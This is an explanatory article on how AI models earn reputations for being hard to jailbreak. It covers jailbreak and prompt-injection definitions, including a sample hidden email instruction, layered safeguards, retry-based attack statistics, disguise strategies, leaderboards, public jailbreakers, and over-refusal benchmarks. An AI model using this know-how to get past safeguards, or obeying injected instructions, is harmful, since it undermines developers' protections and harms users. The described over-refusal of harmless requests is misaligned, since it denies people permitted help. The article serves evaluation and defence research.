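# How AI models earn reputations for being hard to jailbreak, and whether those reputations hold

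## What does it mean for a model to be hard to jailbreak?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions on almost anything, including some that could help a person break into a computer network or work with a dangerous virus. Developers build safeguards to prevent that kind of help: they train the model to decline, put filters around it, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets the model to help anyway. Some models have gained reputations for being very hard to jailbreak, and others for being easy. These reputations are about robustness, which is how well the safeguards hold when someone deliberately tries to get past them.

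Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the research, define a jailbreak formally. An attacker starts with a harmful prompt $P$ that the model would normally refuse, rewrites it as $P_j = T(P)$, and gets a response $R$. A judge, who may be a person or another model, then decides whether $R$ fulfils the intent of $P$. The judge looks at the original request because the rewritten one may disguise its purpose. This definition excludes cases where the model would have answered the original request anyway, and cases where the model complies but its answer is useless to the attacker.

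It also matters whether a jailbreak works once or repeatedly. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies sets aside one-off cases where a model says something toxic and focuses on universal jailbreaks, which he compares to a recipe. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking, though testers set different thresholds for "most".

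### Prompt injection and retraining

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read while working, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though its user had given them. For example, an assistant that summarises someone's inbox might read an email with a hidden line telling it to forward the invoices to a stranger. The instruction came from the attacker, not the user, but forwarding mail is an ordinary part of the assistant's job, so the attacker has no refusal to overcome.

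*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a paper on malware built out of prompts, treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate steps of an attack. Injection puts the attacker's text in front of the model, and a jailbreak, if the text contains one, gets the model to do what its training would have ruled out. Usage varies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the GPT-6 Astra model in September, also counts a user's direct attempt to override a developer's instructions as prompt injection. But it scores jailbreaks separately, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

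Retraining can also stop a model from refusing, without a clever prompt. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads them can train the model further on examples of it complying until it stops refusing, then run it without filters. Xu and colleagues leave retraining out of their analysis because they want to study weaknesses in the model's own behaviour. So when a model with open weights is called "hard to jailbreak", the description only applies to copies that nobody has tampered with.

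### What happens to one harmful request

OpenAI restricts some of the help GPT-6 Astra gives ordinary users, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. The person asking might or might not be a vaccine researcher, and the request has to get through several layers of safeguards.

The first is a safety classifier, a separate system that checks what goes into or comes out of a model. OpenAI's fast first-tier classifier only sorts by topic, so it flags the conversation containing the virus question for a closer look because the question is about biology, no matter who sent it. Anthropic described a blunter arrangement when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. When a classifier detects a request about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable, and the user sees a notice of the switch.

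If the question reaches the main model, the model may decline because of its refusal training. A model that has only learned to predict text has no consistent tendency to refuse anything. Developers then train it further on large numbers of harmful and harmless requests, rewarding it for declining the first kind and answering the second. Many now add adversarial training, in which another model writes jailbreaks and the main model learns to resist them. The result is a learned tendency spread through the model's weights, with no list of forbidden topics to check. This is roughly why wording matters so much, since a request phrased unlike anything in the training may not trigger a refusal.

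When the model does begin to answer in higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs classifiers on its activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check reviews what the model has produced, then blocks the reply or lets it continue. A slower model, trained to reason about safety policy, also compares replies in flagged conversations with a catalogue of threats and blocks any high-risk replies.

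The last layer of protection applies to the user's account. Someone who keeps sending requests of this kind can trigger an automated review and sometimes a human one, after which OpenAI may tighten the filters for that user, restrict access or ban the account. These measures limit further attempts but can't take back an answer already given. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. The vaccine researcher can ask their organisation to apply for vetted access with looser restrictions.

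### The model and the system

An attacker who faces all these layers has a different problem from one who faces the trained model alone. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, sold to the public with the full safeguards and to selected organisations with some of them lifted. Anthropic kept that arrangement in November with the releases described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). How robust "the model" is therefore depends on which of the two products someone is using.

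A model can seem much easier to jailbreak when it is tested without its production filters. OpenAI tested its models with those filters off, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, refused 5.8% of the prompts in the high-risk biology set, and Astra refused 97.3%. But in July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Sol was one of two models out of four to withstand every attack in its tests, which covered filters and monitors as well as refusal training. The results are compatible because the two organisations used different attacks, and OpenAI had built its prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models, so a low score for Sol was expected. Still, anyone who had read only the 5.8% figure would have badly misjudged the product people were using.

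If a system relies only on the model's trained refusals, nothing else stops a jailbreak that gets past them. In *Security Stress Test*, Kellin Pelrine reports that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes. A company that built a service on this model and added no filters of its own would be just as vulnerable.

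### Two ways of counting success

Testers often summarize an attack with one figure, the attack success rate, but they use the term for two different calculations. Suppose they try each of ten harmful requests twenty times, for two hundred attempts in total, and eight attempts succeed. Four requests work once, two work twice, and four never work. The success rate is 4% if the testers count attempts (8 of 200), but 60% if they count requests that worked at least once (6 of 10). If all eight successes had come from a single request, the first figure would still be 4%, but the second would be only 10%.

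Repetition alone drives the two figures apart. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. One method scored 31% and the other 89%. But the first got one response per request, while the second got 392 and kept the best. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the scores could not show which method was better.

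They also asked a smaller Llama 2 model questions from another study's test set, fifty times each, without a jailbreak and with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success, though some questions, such as one asking for tips on adult dating apps, were hardly harmful. Developers have long since replaced Llama 2, but repeated tries can raise the chance of at least one success with any model whose answers vary.

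Which count to prefer depends on the attacker. Someone who can retry without penalty cares about breaking a request at least once. The per-attempt figure better fits someone who loses the account after a handful of blocked attempts, which is one reason estimates of robustness should include account monitoring. OpenAI gives scores for a range of attempt budgets in its multi-turn tests, and with a budget of $n$ the model passes only if all $n$ attacks fail to get unsafe help. The kind of harm matters too. OpenAI expects that a person trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about one answer getting past one layer of protection. A universal jailbreak would be far more useful to that person than a single lucky success.

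Both counts depend on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example in which two systems each actually comply with half the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly missed successes on the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. A reader would conclude that the second system was clearly safer, though only the judge's mistakes differed.

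### Hard for whom, and at what?

"Hard to jailbreak" is therefore an unfinished sentence. It needs the harm, the attacker, the attacker's access and the cost.

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures robustness as the estimated price of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the price for xAI's Grok 4.5 at $58 for an attack that worked in every domain tested, and at $24 for cybersecurity alone. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000.

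Those prices assume a low-effort attacker. With expertise, attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says the tests left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees a refusal, adjusts the prompt and tries again. That is a large omission, since a determined attacker would naturally try again. Gleave also says the results are split by domain because the people who write ransomware are seldom the people who want a biological weapon, so an average over both wouldn't show how hard the model is for either group to jailbreak.

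How hard a model is to jailbreak depends on the attacker's access as much as on their skill. An ordinary user sees only the model's replies, which researchers call black-box access. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's internals and use them to compute a better attack. Developers often give testers a level of access between these two. The four outside firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra before release could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, and OpenAI's own testers could read the model's reasoning and its internal safeguard policies. If testers with this extra access fail to jailbreak a model, that is stronger evidence of its resistance than the same failure by a member of the public.

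No model is considered unbreakable, so a model is hard to jailbreak if doing so takes a lot of time and effort. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them require enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. OpenAI expects that some will exist for any model of this general kind. Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although his attackers still broke every system they tried. Whether seven hours counts as "hard" depends on how much time an attacker is willing to spend.

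### The opposite error

A model can score well on all of these tests by refusing everything. Xu and colleagues point out that a defence which always returned safe-looking but empty answers could appear robust. Its error would be over-refusal, which means declining or blocking harmless requests. A robustness figure therefore means little without an over-refusal figure beside it.

Safe handling of harmful prompts and wrongful refusal of harmless ones can rise together, even when a developer is trying to increase the first and reduce the second. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals. That was true across OpenAI's general tests. In biology, though, the share of harmless prompts wrongly refused doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, according to the company's own figures, while safe handling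 of the most severe prompts rose from 94.3% to 99.8%.

An outside test found the same pattern. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. When SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, it refused 83% of the prompts it was supposed to refuse and answered 95% of the harmless ones. Most people would probably accept a few more refusals of harmless prompts for better protection against biological weapons. The tradeoff is harder to judge for GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family, which also beat its predecessors on the jailbreak tests. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

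## How does a model come to be known as hard to jailbreak?

Most people who call a model hard to jailbreak have probably never tried it themselves. They have read the developer's announcement, seen a ranking or a screenshot, or had a harmless question refused. Some of these impressions are based on careful tests and others on no testing at all, and people who repeat the claim tend not to say which. There appears to be no published survey of what users or jailbreakers think, so a claim that a model "has a reputation" is usually one person's impression.

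### Developers and their rivals

The developer usually makes the first claim, on launch day, when few outsiders have had time to check it. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it called the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI chose the attacks and tested only its own models, so these results can't be used to compare Astra with Claude or Gemini. OpenAI also checks new models against jailbreaks that worked in earlier rounds of testing, which is sensible but means a new model should do well on those attacks almost by design.

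Developers have some reason to be careful, since strangers will start attacking the model within hours. Their system cards often include unflattering results, such as the rise in wrongly refused biology prompts that OpenAI reported for Astra. The figures that reach the press tend to be simpler. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported that an outside bug bounty, which pays people to find flaws, had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. That could mean a thousand amateurs trying for an hour each or five experts working full time for five weeks, which would be very different tests.

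A good result in a competitor's test would be more credible, because a competitor gains nothing by making the model look good. Such tests are rare, but in 2025 OpenAI published the results of running its internal safety tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Attack papers and prize money

Researchers who invent a jailbreak usually try it on several models and publish a table of attack success rates. The model with the lowest rate appears hardest to jailbreak, and Claude and Llama 2 both owed part of their early reputations to such tables. But each table measures resistance only to the attacks in its paper. The researchers mainly want to show that their attack works, so they have little reason to spend weeks adapting it to the one model on which it rarely worked.

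A model's jailbreak success rate can also be low only in comparison with other models. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of the security company F5, describes a study that tested one jailbreak on 26 models. The jailbreak succeeded 94% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and 35% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate of the 26.

Competitions and bounties offer prize money, which should attract better attackers. They test whether the participants can break the system under the organiser's rules before the deadline. The organiser is often the developer, which wants the prize to go unclaimed but also wants to find flaws before someone else does.

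An unclaimed prize is weaker evidence that a model is hard to jailbreak if some of the people most likely to win it stayed away. The best-known public jailbreaker, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, declined to take part in a $30,000 Anthropic bounty. The notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast interview from December 2025, list Pliny's complaints, which may or may not be fair: bugs in the interface, mistakes by the judge, changes to the goal partway through, and Anthropic's refusal to release the data openly.

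### A perfect score on 37 prompts

In February 2025 Holistic AI, a London company, tested Anthropic's newly released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It ran the test on the platform it sells for auditing and managing AI models. Holistic AI gave Claude 37 jailbreak prompts, including well-known types such as "Do Anything Now", which had circulated online for about two years. Claude resisted all 37. Holistic AI also gave it 200 other prompts on sensitive topics, and a language model and human reviewers judged none of its answers unsafe.

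Holistic AI put a question mark after "The Most Secure Model Yet" in its title, and in the text it limited the claim to models it had tested so far in 2025. A week later, Lazzaro (2025) covered the story for Fortune in *Anthropic’s Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet*. He gave the number of prompts (37), reported that OpenAI's o1 had also resisted all of them, and warned that security isn't the same as safety. The headline left out most of this, though it did attribute the claim to "an independent audit". Holistic AI then reposted the headline on its site, next to a pitch for its platform.

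The auditor was independent of Anthropic in that it doesn't make the model, but it had something to sell, and a story about a clear winner attracts more attention than one about a tie. The result on jailbreaks was a tie, as the table shows. It combines the Claude audit with Holistic AI's *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library*, which gives results for other models on the same prompts. Holistic AI reports unsafe answers across all 237 prompts, so the last column subtracts the failures on the 37 jailbreaks.

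| Model | Jailbreak prompts resisted, of 37 | Unsafe answers to the other 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 37 | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 36 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12 | 2 |
| Grok 3 | 1 | no data |

Claude beat o1 only on the other 200 prompts. According to Lazzaro, an "unsafe" answer to one of these could be pseudoscientific health advice, a subtly biased hiring recommendation or a risky investment tip without a disclaimer. DeepSeek R1, which did very poorly on the jailbreaks, gave fewer of these unsafe answers than o1. So a headline about security was based on a lead that had little to do with jailbreaking.

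Thirty-seven prompts are also too few to separate the leading models. Suppose they were a random sample of attacks of this kind, and a model fell for one such attack in 13. Its chance of a perfect score would still be

$$\left(\tfrac{12}{13}\right)^{37} \approx 0.05.$$

GPT-4.5's single failure is therefore almost no evidence that it was weaker than Claude. The gap between Claude and Grok 3 is far too large to be luck, but it shows only that Claude resisted familiar prompts, which a developer can easily train against. Claude might have done worse against an attacker who kept adjusting the prompt.

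Three months later, another security company, Lakera, got a less favorable result from the same model. Its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet Risk Report* (2025) ranked the model second, with an overall risk score of 31.54 and category scores ranging from 0 at best to 56.7 at worst. Lakera tested the model in several kinds of application and with different developer instructions, so its score covers more than jailbreaks and doesn't contradict the earlier result. But a buyer who had seen only the Fortune headline would have expected a score closer to zero.

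### From Phare to "Claude is safer"

In December 2025 Giskard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, published a new version of Phare, its benchmark for invented facts, bias, harmful content and jailbreaks. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports that every Anthropic model tested had a jailbreak resistance rate above 75%. Every Google model except Gemini 3.0 Pro scored below 50%, and the lowest rates were around 27%. Google DeepMind helps to fund Phare, so Giskard is unlikely to have skewed these results in its sponsor's favor, but its business does benefit when results look alarming.

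Phare uses publicly documented jailbreaks, and Berenstein concludes that current safeguards may work against casual misuse but remain inadequate against more determined attackers. Some smaller models did better than larger ones, probably because they couldn't follow an elaborate role-play or decode a disguised request. A model that fails to understand a jailbreak scores the same as one that recognises and refuses it. A resistance rate of just over 75% also means that nearly a quarter of the attempts succeeded.

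3L3C, a blog for corporate security teams, dropped much of this caution. It published at least six posts about the results, including *Claude Sets the Bar for Safer AI in Security Teams*. Another, *Claude Leads on LLM Security for Cyber Defense Teams*, takes its figures from an unnamed "source article" about the benchmark. It gives a success rate of roughly 75–80% for "certain recent versions" of Claude, then moves on to Claude in general and suggests that it leads because Anthropic builds safety in throughout training. Phare tested the models' answers, so it can't show which part of the training produced them. The post does tell companies to run their own tests.

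Another post on the same blog, 3L3C's *Claude for Cybersecurity*, offers even less evidence. It repeats the claim that Claude outperforms other models at cybersecurity work, and says the claim matters "even if you can't access the original write-up behind a bot check". Being good at security work is also different from being hard to jailbreak, though people can cite both as reasons to call Claude the safe choice.

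Five months earlier, in July 2025, Giskard's *Phare LLM Benchmark* (2025) ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro first and the best Claude model sixth, so someone could have cited Phare in Google's favor. That ranking averaged three other parts of the benchmark and excluded the jailbreak results, which Giskard was still withholding while it notified the developers. The December results also did not cover every model that people would soon call Claude. In April 2026, Giskard (2026) was still waiting for full access to Anthropic's more capable Mythos models and had not yet run Phare on them.

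### Leaderboards

A leaderboard seems to avoid stale results, because its owner can keep testing. F5 Labs publishes a monthly table of the ten highest-scoring models on its Comprehensive AI Security Index, or CASI, which mixes common jailbreaks with prompt injections. F5 sells security products and runs the index with its own red-teaming tool. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet ninth in December 2025, nine months after the Fortune headline, behind four newer Claude models and four of OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

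The scores are published to two decimal places but can move by more than ten points in a month. One large Qwen model scored 92.37 in May 2026, 77.58 in June, 81.13 in July and 93.18 in August. Every model in both the May and June top tens lost points between those months, and every model in both the July and August top tens gained them. The test itself probably changed, since F5 adds new attacks to it from time to time. It's unlikely that so many developers weakened their safeguards together and then repaired them together. Scores from different months may therefore not be comparable.

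F5's archive also contains an apparent copying error. Its CASI table for February 2026 matches the April table in every row and every decimal, so anyone who used the archive to trace a model's progress between those months would see no change.

The choice of attacks matters as much as the date. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks models by the price of a universal jailbreak, which a fixed set of prompts can't measure. Cisco (2026), which also sells security products, tested models in multi-turn conversations and found that none resisted every attack. Nova 2 Lite, a small Amazon model, had the lowest attack success rate, at 7.89%. It isn't particularly known for being hard to jailbreak, which suggests that a model needs a well-known brand or a good headline, as well as a good score, to earn that reputation.

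### Pliny and the launch-week jailbreak

Individual attackers can undo a model's reputation faster than any leaderboard can build one. Early on, attackers mostly ranked their own methods. Fortune (2023) described Jailbreak Chat, a website where people posted jailbreaks for ChatGPT and similar chatbots and voted on how well they worked. The votes showed which prompts were popular but gave little indication of which models were hard to jailbreak.

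Pliny changed the format by attacking new models almost as soon as they came out. According to VentureBeat (2024), OpenAI launched GPT-4o at around 10:30 a.m. on May 13, 2024, and Pliny posted a working jailbreak at 2:29 that afternoon. OpenAI blocked that prompt, and has since replaced the model and added more layers of safeguards to its successors. But jailbreaking models in their launch week became customary, and people now treat the number of hours before a model is jailbroken as a kind of score.

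A launch-week jailbreak post is a poor measure of how hard a model is to jailbreak. It shows that a very skilled person got the model to do something it would normally refuse, and that person chose the task. With GPT-4o, VentureBeat's examples were explicit song lyrics and an attempt to diagnose a patient from an X-ray. Neither shows whether the same prompt would have produced useful help with a biological weapon. The post also leaves out how many attempts failed before one worked.

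Pliny has never claimed to be neutral. In the VentureBeat interview, Pliny called each new jailbreak a "personal victory" over well-funded researchers, described guardrails as fairly fruitless, and mentioned earning money from contract work that included red-teaming. Someone with these views has a strong incentive to publish successes. That incentive doesn't make the successes false, and Pliny argues that publishing them helps developers find flaws before those flaws do real damage.

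A screenshot of an apparent jailbreak doesn't show how often the attacker retried, whether the answer is correct, or which model wrote it. The model can be in doubt with Claude Fable 5 because the system hands some requests to the older Opus 4.8. After Pliny posted screenshots of an apparent Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026, Anthropic examined them and disputed the claim. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company maintains that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic can presumably compare a screenshot with its own records, but outsiders can't, so they have to trust either the attacker or the company whose product is under attack.

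A published prompt is better evidence, because other people can try it. Anyone could paste Pliny's GPT-4o prompt into ChatGPT and see what happened. But publishing a working jailbreak also gives it to people who want to misuse it and shows the developer what to block, so others may not be able to test it for long. Pliny told VentureBeat that no developer had ever fully fixed one of these jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words would get them working again, but this is also hard for outsiders to confirm.

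Part of the trouble is that developers and attackers disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, developed with partners in its cybersecurity programme. The two sides could use a shared scale to settle whether a screenshot of publicly available chemistry is a jailbreak or just an embarrassment. But a developer has an interest in what the scale counts as a jailbreak and how severe it rates each one, and attackers may not accept a scale that a developer helped to write.

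### Being refused, and hearing about it

Far more people encounter a model's safeguards by accident than by attacking them. They ask about a medication or a security bug, and the model declines or an older one answers instead. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the launch of Fable 5, describes the model as limiting what users can do "in an unprecedented way". Someone who runs into those limits every day could easily conclude that the model is very hard to jailbreak, but they have only seen how it treats ordinary requests from people who accept the first refusal. These users don't need a commercial motive to spread the impression, since a refusal is annoying enough to complain about.

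Language models now repeat the impression too. Opper's *Which AI has the strictest safety guardrails?*, a 2026 poll, put that question to six models and offered Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Llama as answers. All six, including Claude Opus 4.6, chose Claude. The poll involved no testing. The question was about strictness, but Grok's answer also called Claude "the hardest to circumvent", and DeepSeek's described it as less prone to jailbreaking. GPT-5.4's answer described its basis more accurately, referring to Claude's "reputation for conservative refusals".

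The six models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably included many of the same articles about Claude, so their agreement is closer to one widely repeated claim counted six times than to six separate opinions. If people quote the poll online, it can become training text for later models. The poll also left Amazon off its list of options, so the models couldn't choose it, even though Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate in Cisco's test.

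### Why reputations outlast their evidence

People attach reputations to whole brands, even though testers score individual versions, which can differ widely. Grok is an extreme case. F5 Labs gave Grok 3 a CASI score of 17.94, among the lowest it had recorded, and gave Grok 4.20 a score of 89.61 in April 2026. F5 couldn't tell whether xAI had made a lasting change or only rewritten the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. By July, another version, Grok 4.3, scored just 16.25. A later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 third with 93.31, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Judging by F5's results, it was fair to call some of these versions easy to jailbreak but badly wrong to say so of others.

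The same thing happened to the models Pliny ranked in 2024. Pliny named DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot among the hardest to jailbreak, and Claude Haiku among the easiest. Nine months later DeepSeek R1 resisted only 12 of Holistic AI's 37 prompts, and by spring 2026 a newer Haiku was at the top of F5's table. Pliny may still have been right in 2024. DeepSeek and Copilot ranked as hard to jailbreak because a filter would wipe the whole conversation, and that filter was part of the product, not the model. The 2026 Haiku is also a very different model from the one Pliny attacked.

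Old results stay online after the models and safeguards they measured have changed. The Fortune article still has its headline, although several generations of Claude have come out since. Anthropic warned in a report on its own safeguards that their effectiveness "may shift dynamically" as attackers and defenders adapt to each other, but articles and rankings seldom include such a warning.

Much of what attackers learn is never published, which also distorts the record. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a scanner based on them, tests new models against its whole private catalogue. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure may be too low, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. The trend is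 still good news for Anthropic. But in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the second-highest score on F5's public leaderboard while 0DIN privately held 91 jailbreaks that worked on it. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so outsiders can't convert the 91 into a success rate and compare it with F5's score.

Failed attacks leave even less of a public record. Someone who spends a weekend on a model and gets nowhere has nothing to post, and a researcher whose method doesn't work rarely writes a paper about it. This can make a model look weaker than it is, if a hundred people failed for every one who shared a screenshot of a success, or stronger than it is, if nobody has posted a jailbreak because hardly anyone has tried.

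## Does refusing more often make a model harder to jailbreak?

Frequent refusals are limited evidence that a model is hard to jailbreak. A model that turns down even harmless questions has clearly learned to refuse, whereas one that never refuses doesn't need a jailbreak. But many jailbreaks disguise a harmful request as something else, and a habit of refusing whatever looks dangerous may not help much against them.

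### Llama 2 and Claude 2.1

Two models from 2023, Meta's Llama 2 Chat and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, became the usual examples of over-refusal. A Hacker News thread from that year is titled "Claude 2.1 Refuses to kill a Python process", where "kill" is the ordinary programming term for stopping a program.

Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest that year to measure the problem. It has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe, so a model can't do well by answering everything or by refusing everything. Newer models soon did well on it. Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, answered nearly all the harmless prompts properly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* entry now marks the test as saturated, meaning the best models score too close to perfect for it to distinguish between them.

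Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*, by automating the work. They had one model write harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrite each one as five prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, and about 80,000 passed. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of them, and the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused 49%.

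OR-Bench also has a hard set of about 1,000 prompts, on which Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% and the three sizes of Llama 2 refused between 87% and 96%. Cui and colleagues picked these prompts from those that several leading models had already refused, so the figures don't describe everyday use, though people sometimes quote them as if they did. Some of those refusals may also have been right. The researchers estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote could be harmful, or about 1,440 in the full set. Searching for prompts that many models refuse would tend to collect these harmful ones, unless a later check removed them.

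OR-Bench is best known for finding that models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models by how many of 600 harmful prompts they refused, and again by how many of the hard harmless prompts they refused. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Claude models were near the top of both lists. Mistral's models refused few harmless prompts but answered about 20% more of the harmful ones than Claude did.

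Successive versions of the same model also tended to move along this line. Over three releases, GPT-3.5's refusal rate on the hard harmless prompts fell from 57% to 13%, and the last release refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. Google's Gemini moved in the opposite direction, from refusing 10% of the harmless prompts in 1.0 Pro to 88% in 1.5 Pro, while also becoming much better at refusing harmful ones. Developers have since replaced all these models.

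The 600 harmful prompts were undisguised, however, so these results don't measure how well a model resists attempts to get past its refusals. The correlation shows only that models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that sounded similar.

### Under attack

*FORTRESS* (2025) comes closer to an answer. It tested 26 models on 500 adversarial prompts, which experts wrote to elicit dangerous help, and paired each with a harmless prompt. For each adversarial prompt, experts also wrote four to seven questions for judging how harmful an answer is. Each model gets an average risk score, which rises with the harmfulness of its answers to the adversarial prompts, and an over-refusal score, which rises as it refuses more of the harmless ones. Scale Labs' summary of *FORTRESS*, from the data company Scale AI, highlights four models.

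| Model | Average risk score, of 100 | Over-refusal score, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Among these four models, the more harmless requests a model refused, the safer it was under attack. This gives the popular inference some support, although four models chosen to illustrate a tradeoff will tend to show one. The gaps in over-refusal were also a poor guide to the gaps in risk. Claude over-refused about four times as often as o1, but its risk score was less than eight points lower. Gemini's over-refusal rate was only about four points below o1's, but its risk score was three times as high.

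All four models are also now out of date, and 500 fixed prompts can't show what an attacker who adapts to the model would achieve.

### Caution and discrimination

A simple example separates two things that over-refusal figures mix together. Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses any request above some threshold. Scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0, and scores for harmful requests follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap because some harmless requests sound bad and some harmful ones sound innocent.

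If the model refuses every request that scores above 1, it misses 16% of harmful requests and refuses 16% of harmless ones. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0, the model misses only 2% of harmful requests but refuses half of the harmless ones. Users would find it extremely strict, and it would do very well on a test made of plain harmful requests.

Then an attacker finds a disguise that lowers the score of any harmful request by 2. Disguised requests now have the same scores as harmless ones, so the strict model misses half of them. It can't catch more without also refusing more than half of harmless requests. The strictness still helps a little, since the original threshold would have missed 84%. But an attacker who can try five disguises, each with an independent 50% chance of working, gets through at least once 97% of the time.

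A model can instead get better at telling the two kinds of request apart. If training raises the mean score for harmful requests from 2 to 3, a threshold of 1.5 cuts both error rates to about 7%.

| Distance between means | Refuse above | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Disguised harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 0 | 2% | 50% | 50% |
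| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% | 69% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 16% |

Caution is where the threshold lies, and discrimination is how far apart the curves are. The over-refusal rate alone can't separate them, since the models in the second and fourth rows have the same rate but are very different. The last column also shows that discrimination on ordinary requests isn't quite the same as robustness. The model in the third row is much more pleasant to use than the one in the second and makes fewer mistakes overall, yet it misses more disguised requests. To stop those without refusing a large share of all requests, a developer has to reduce how far a disguise can move the score. This sensitivity to disguise is a third property, and measuring it requires attacking the model.

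Real models don't have a single score, but the example helps explain some measured results. Cui and colleagues gave four models a system prompt that told them to be safe as well as helpful. GPT-3.5 then refused around 35% more of the harmful prompts and around 55% more of the hard harmless ones. If those are percentage points, its refusal rate rose from 62% to about 97% on the harmful prompts and from 13% to about 68% on the hard harmless ones. In the bell-curve picture, the distance between the means stayed at 1.4 standard deviations, so the instruction made the model more cautious but no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The same kind of instruction worked better on Mistral Large, which refused around 20% more of the harmful prompts and only around 10% more of the harmless ones.

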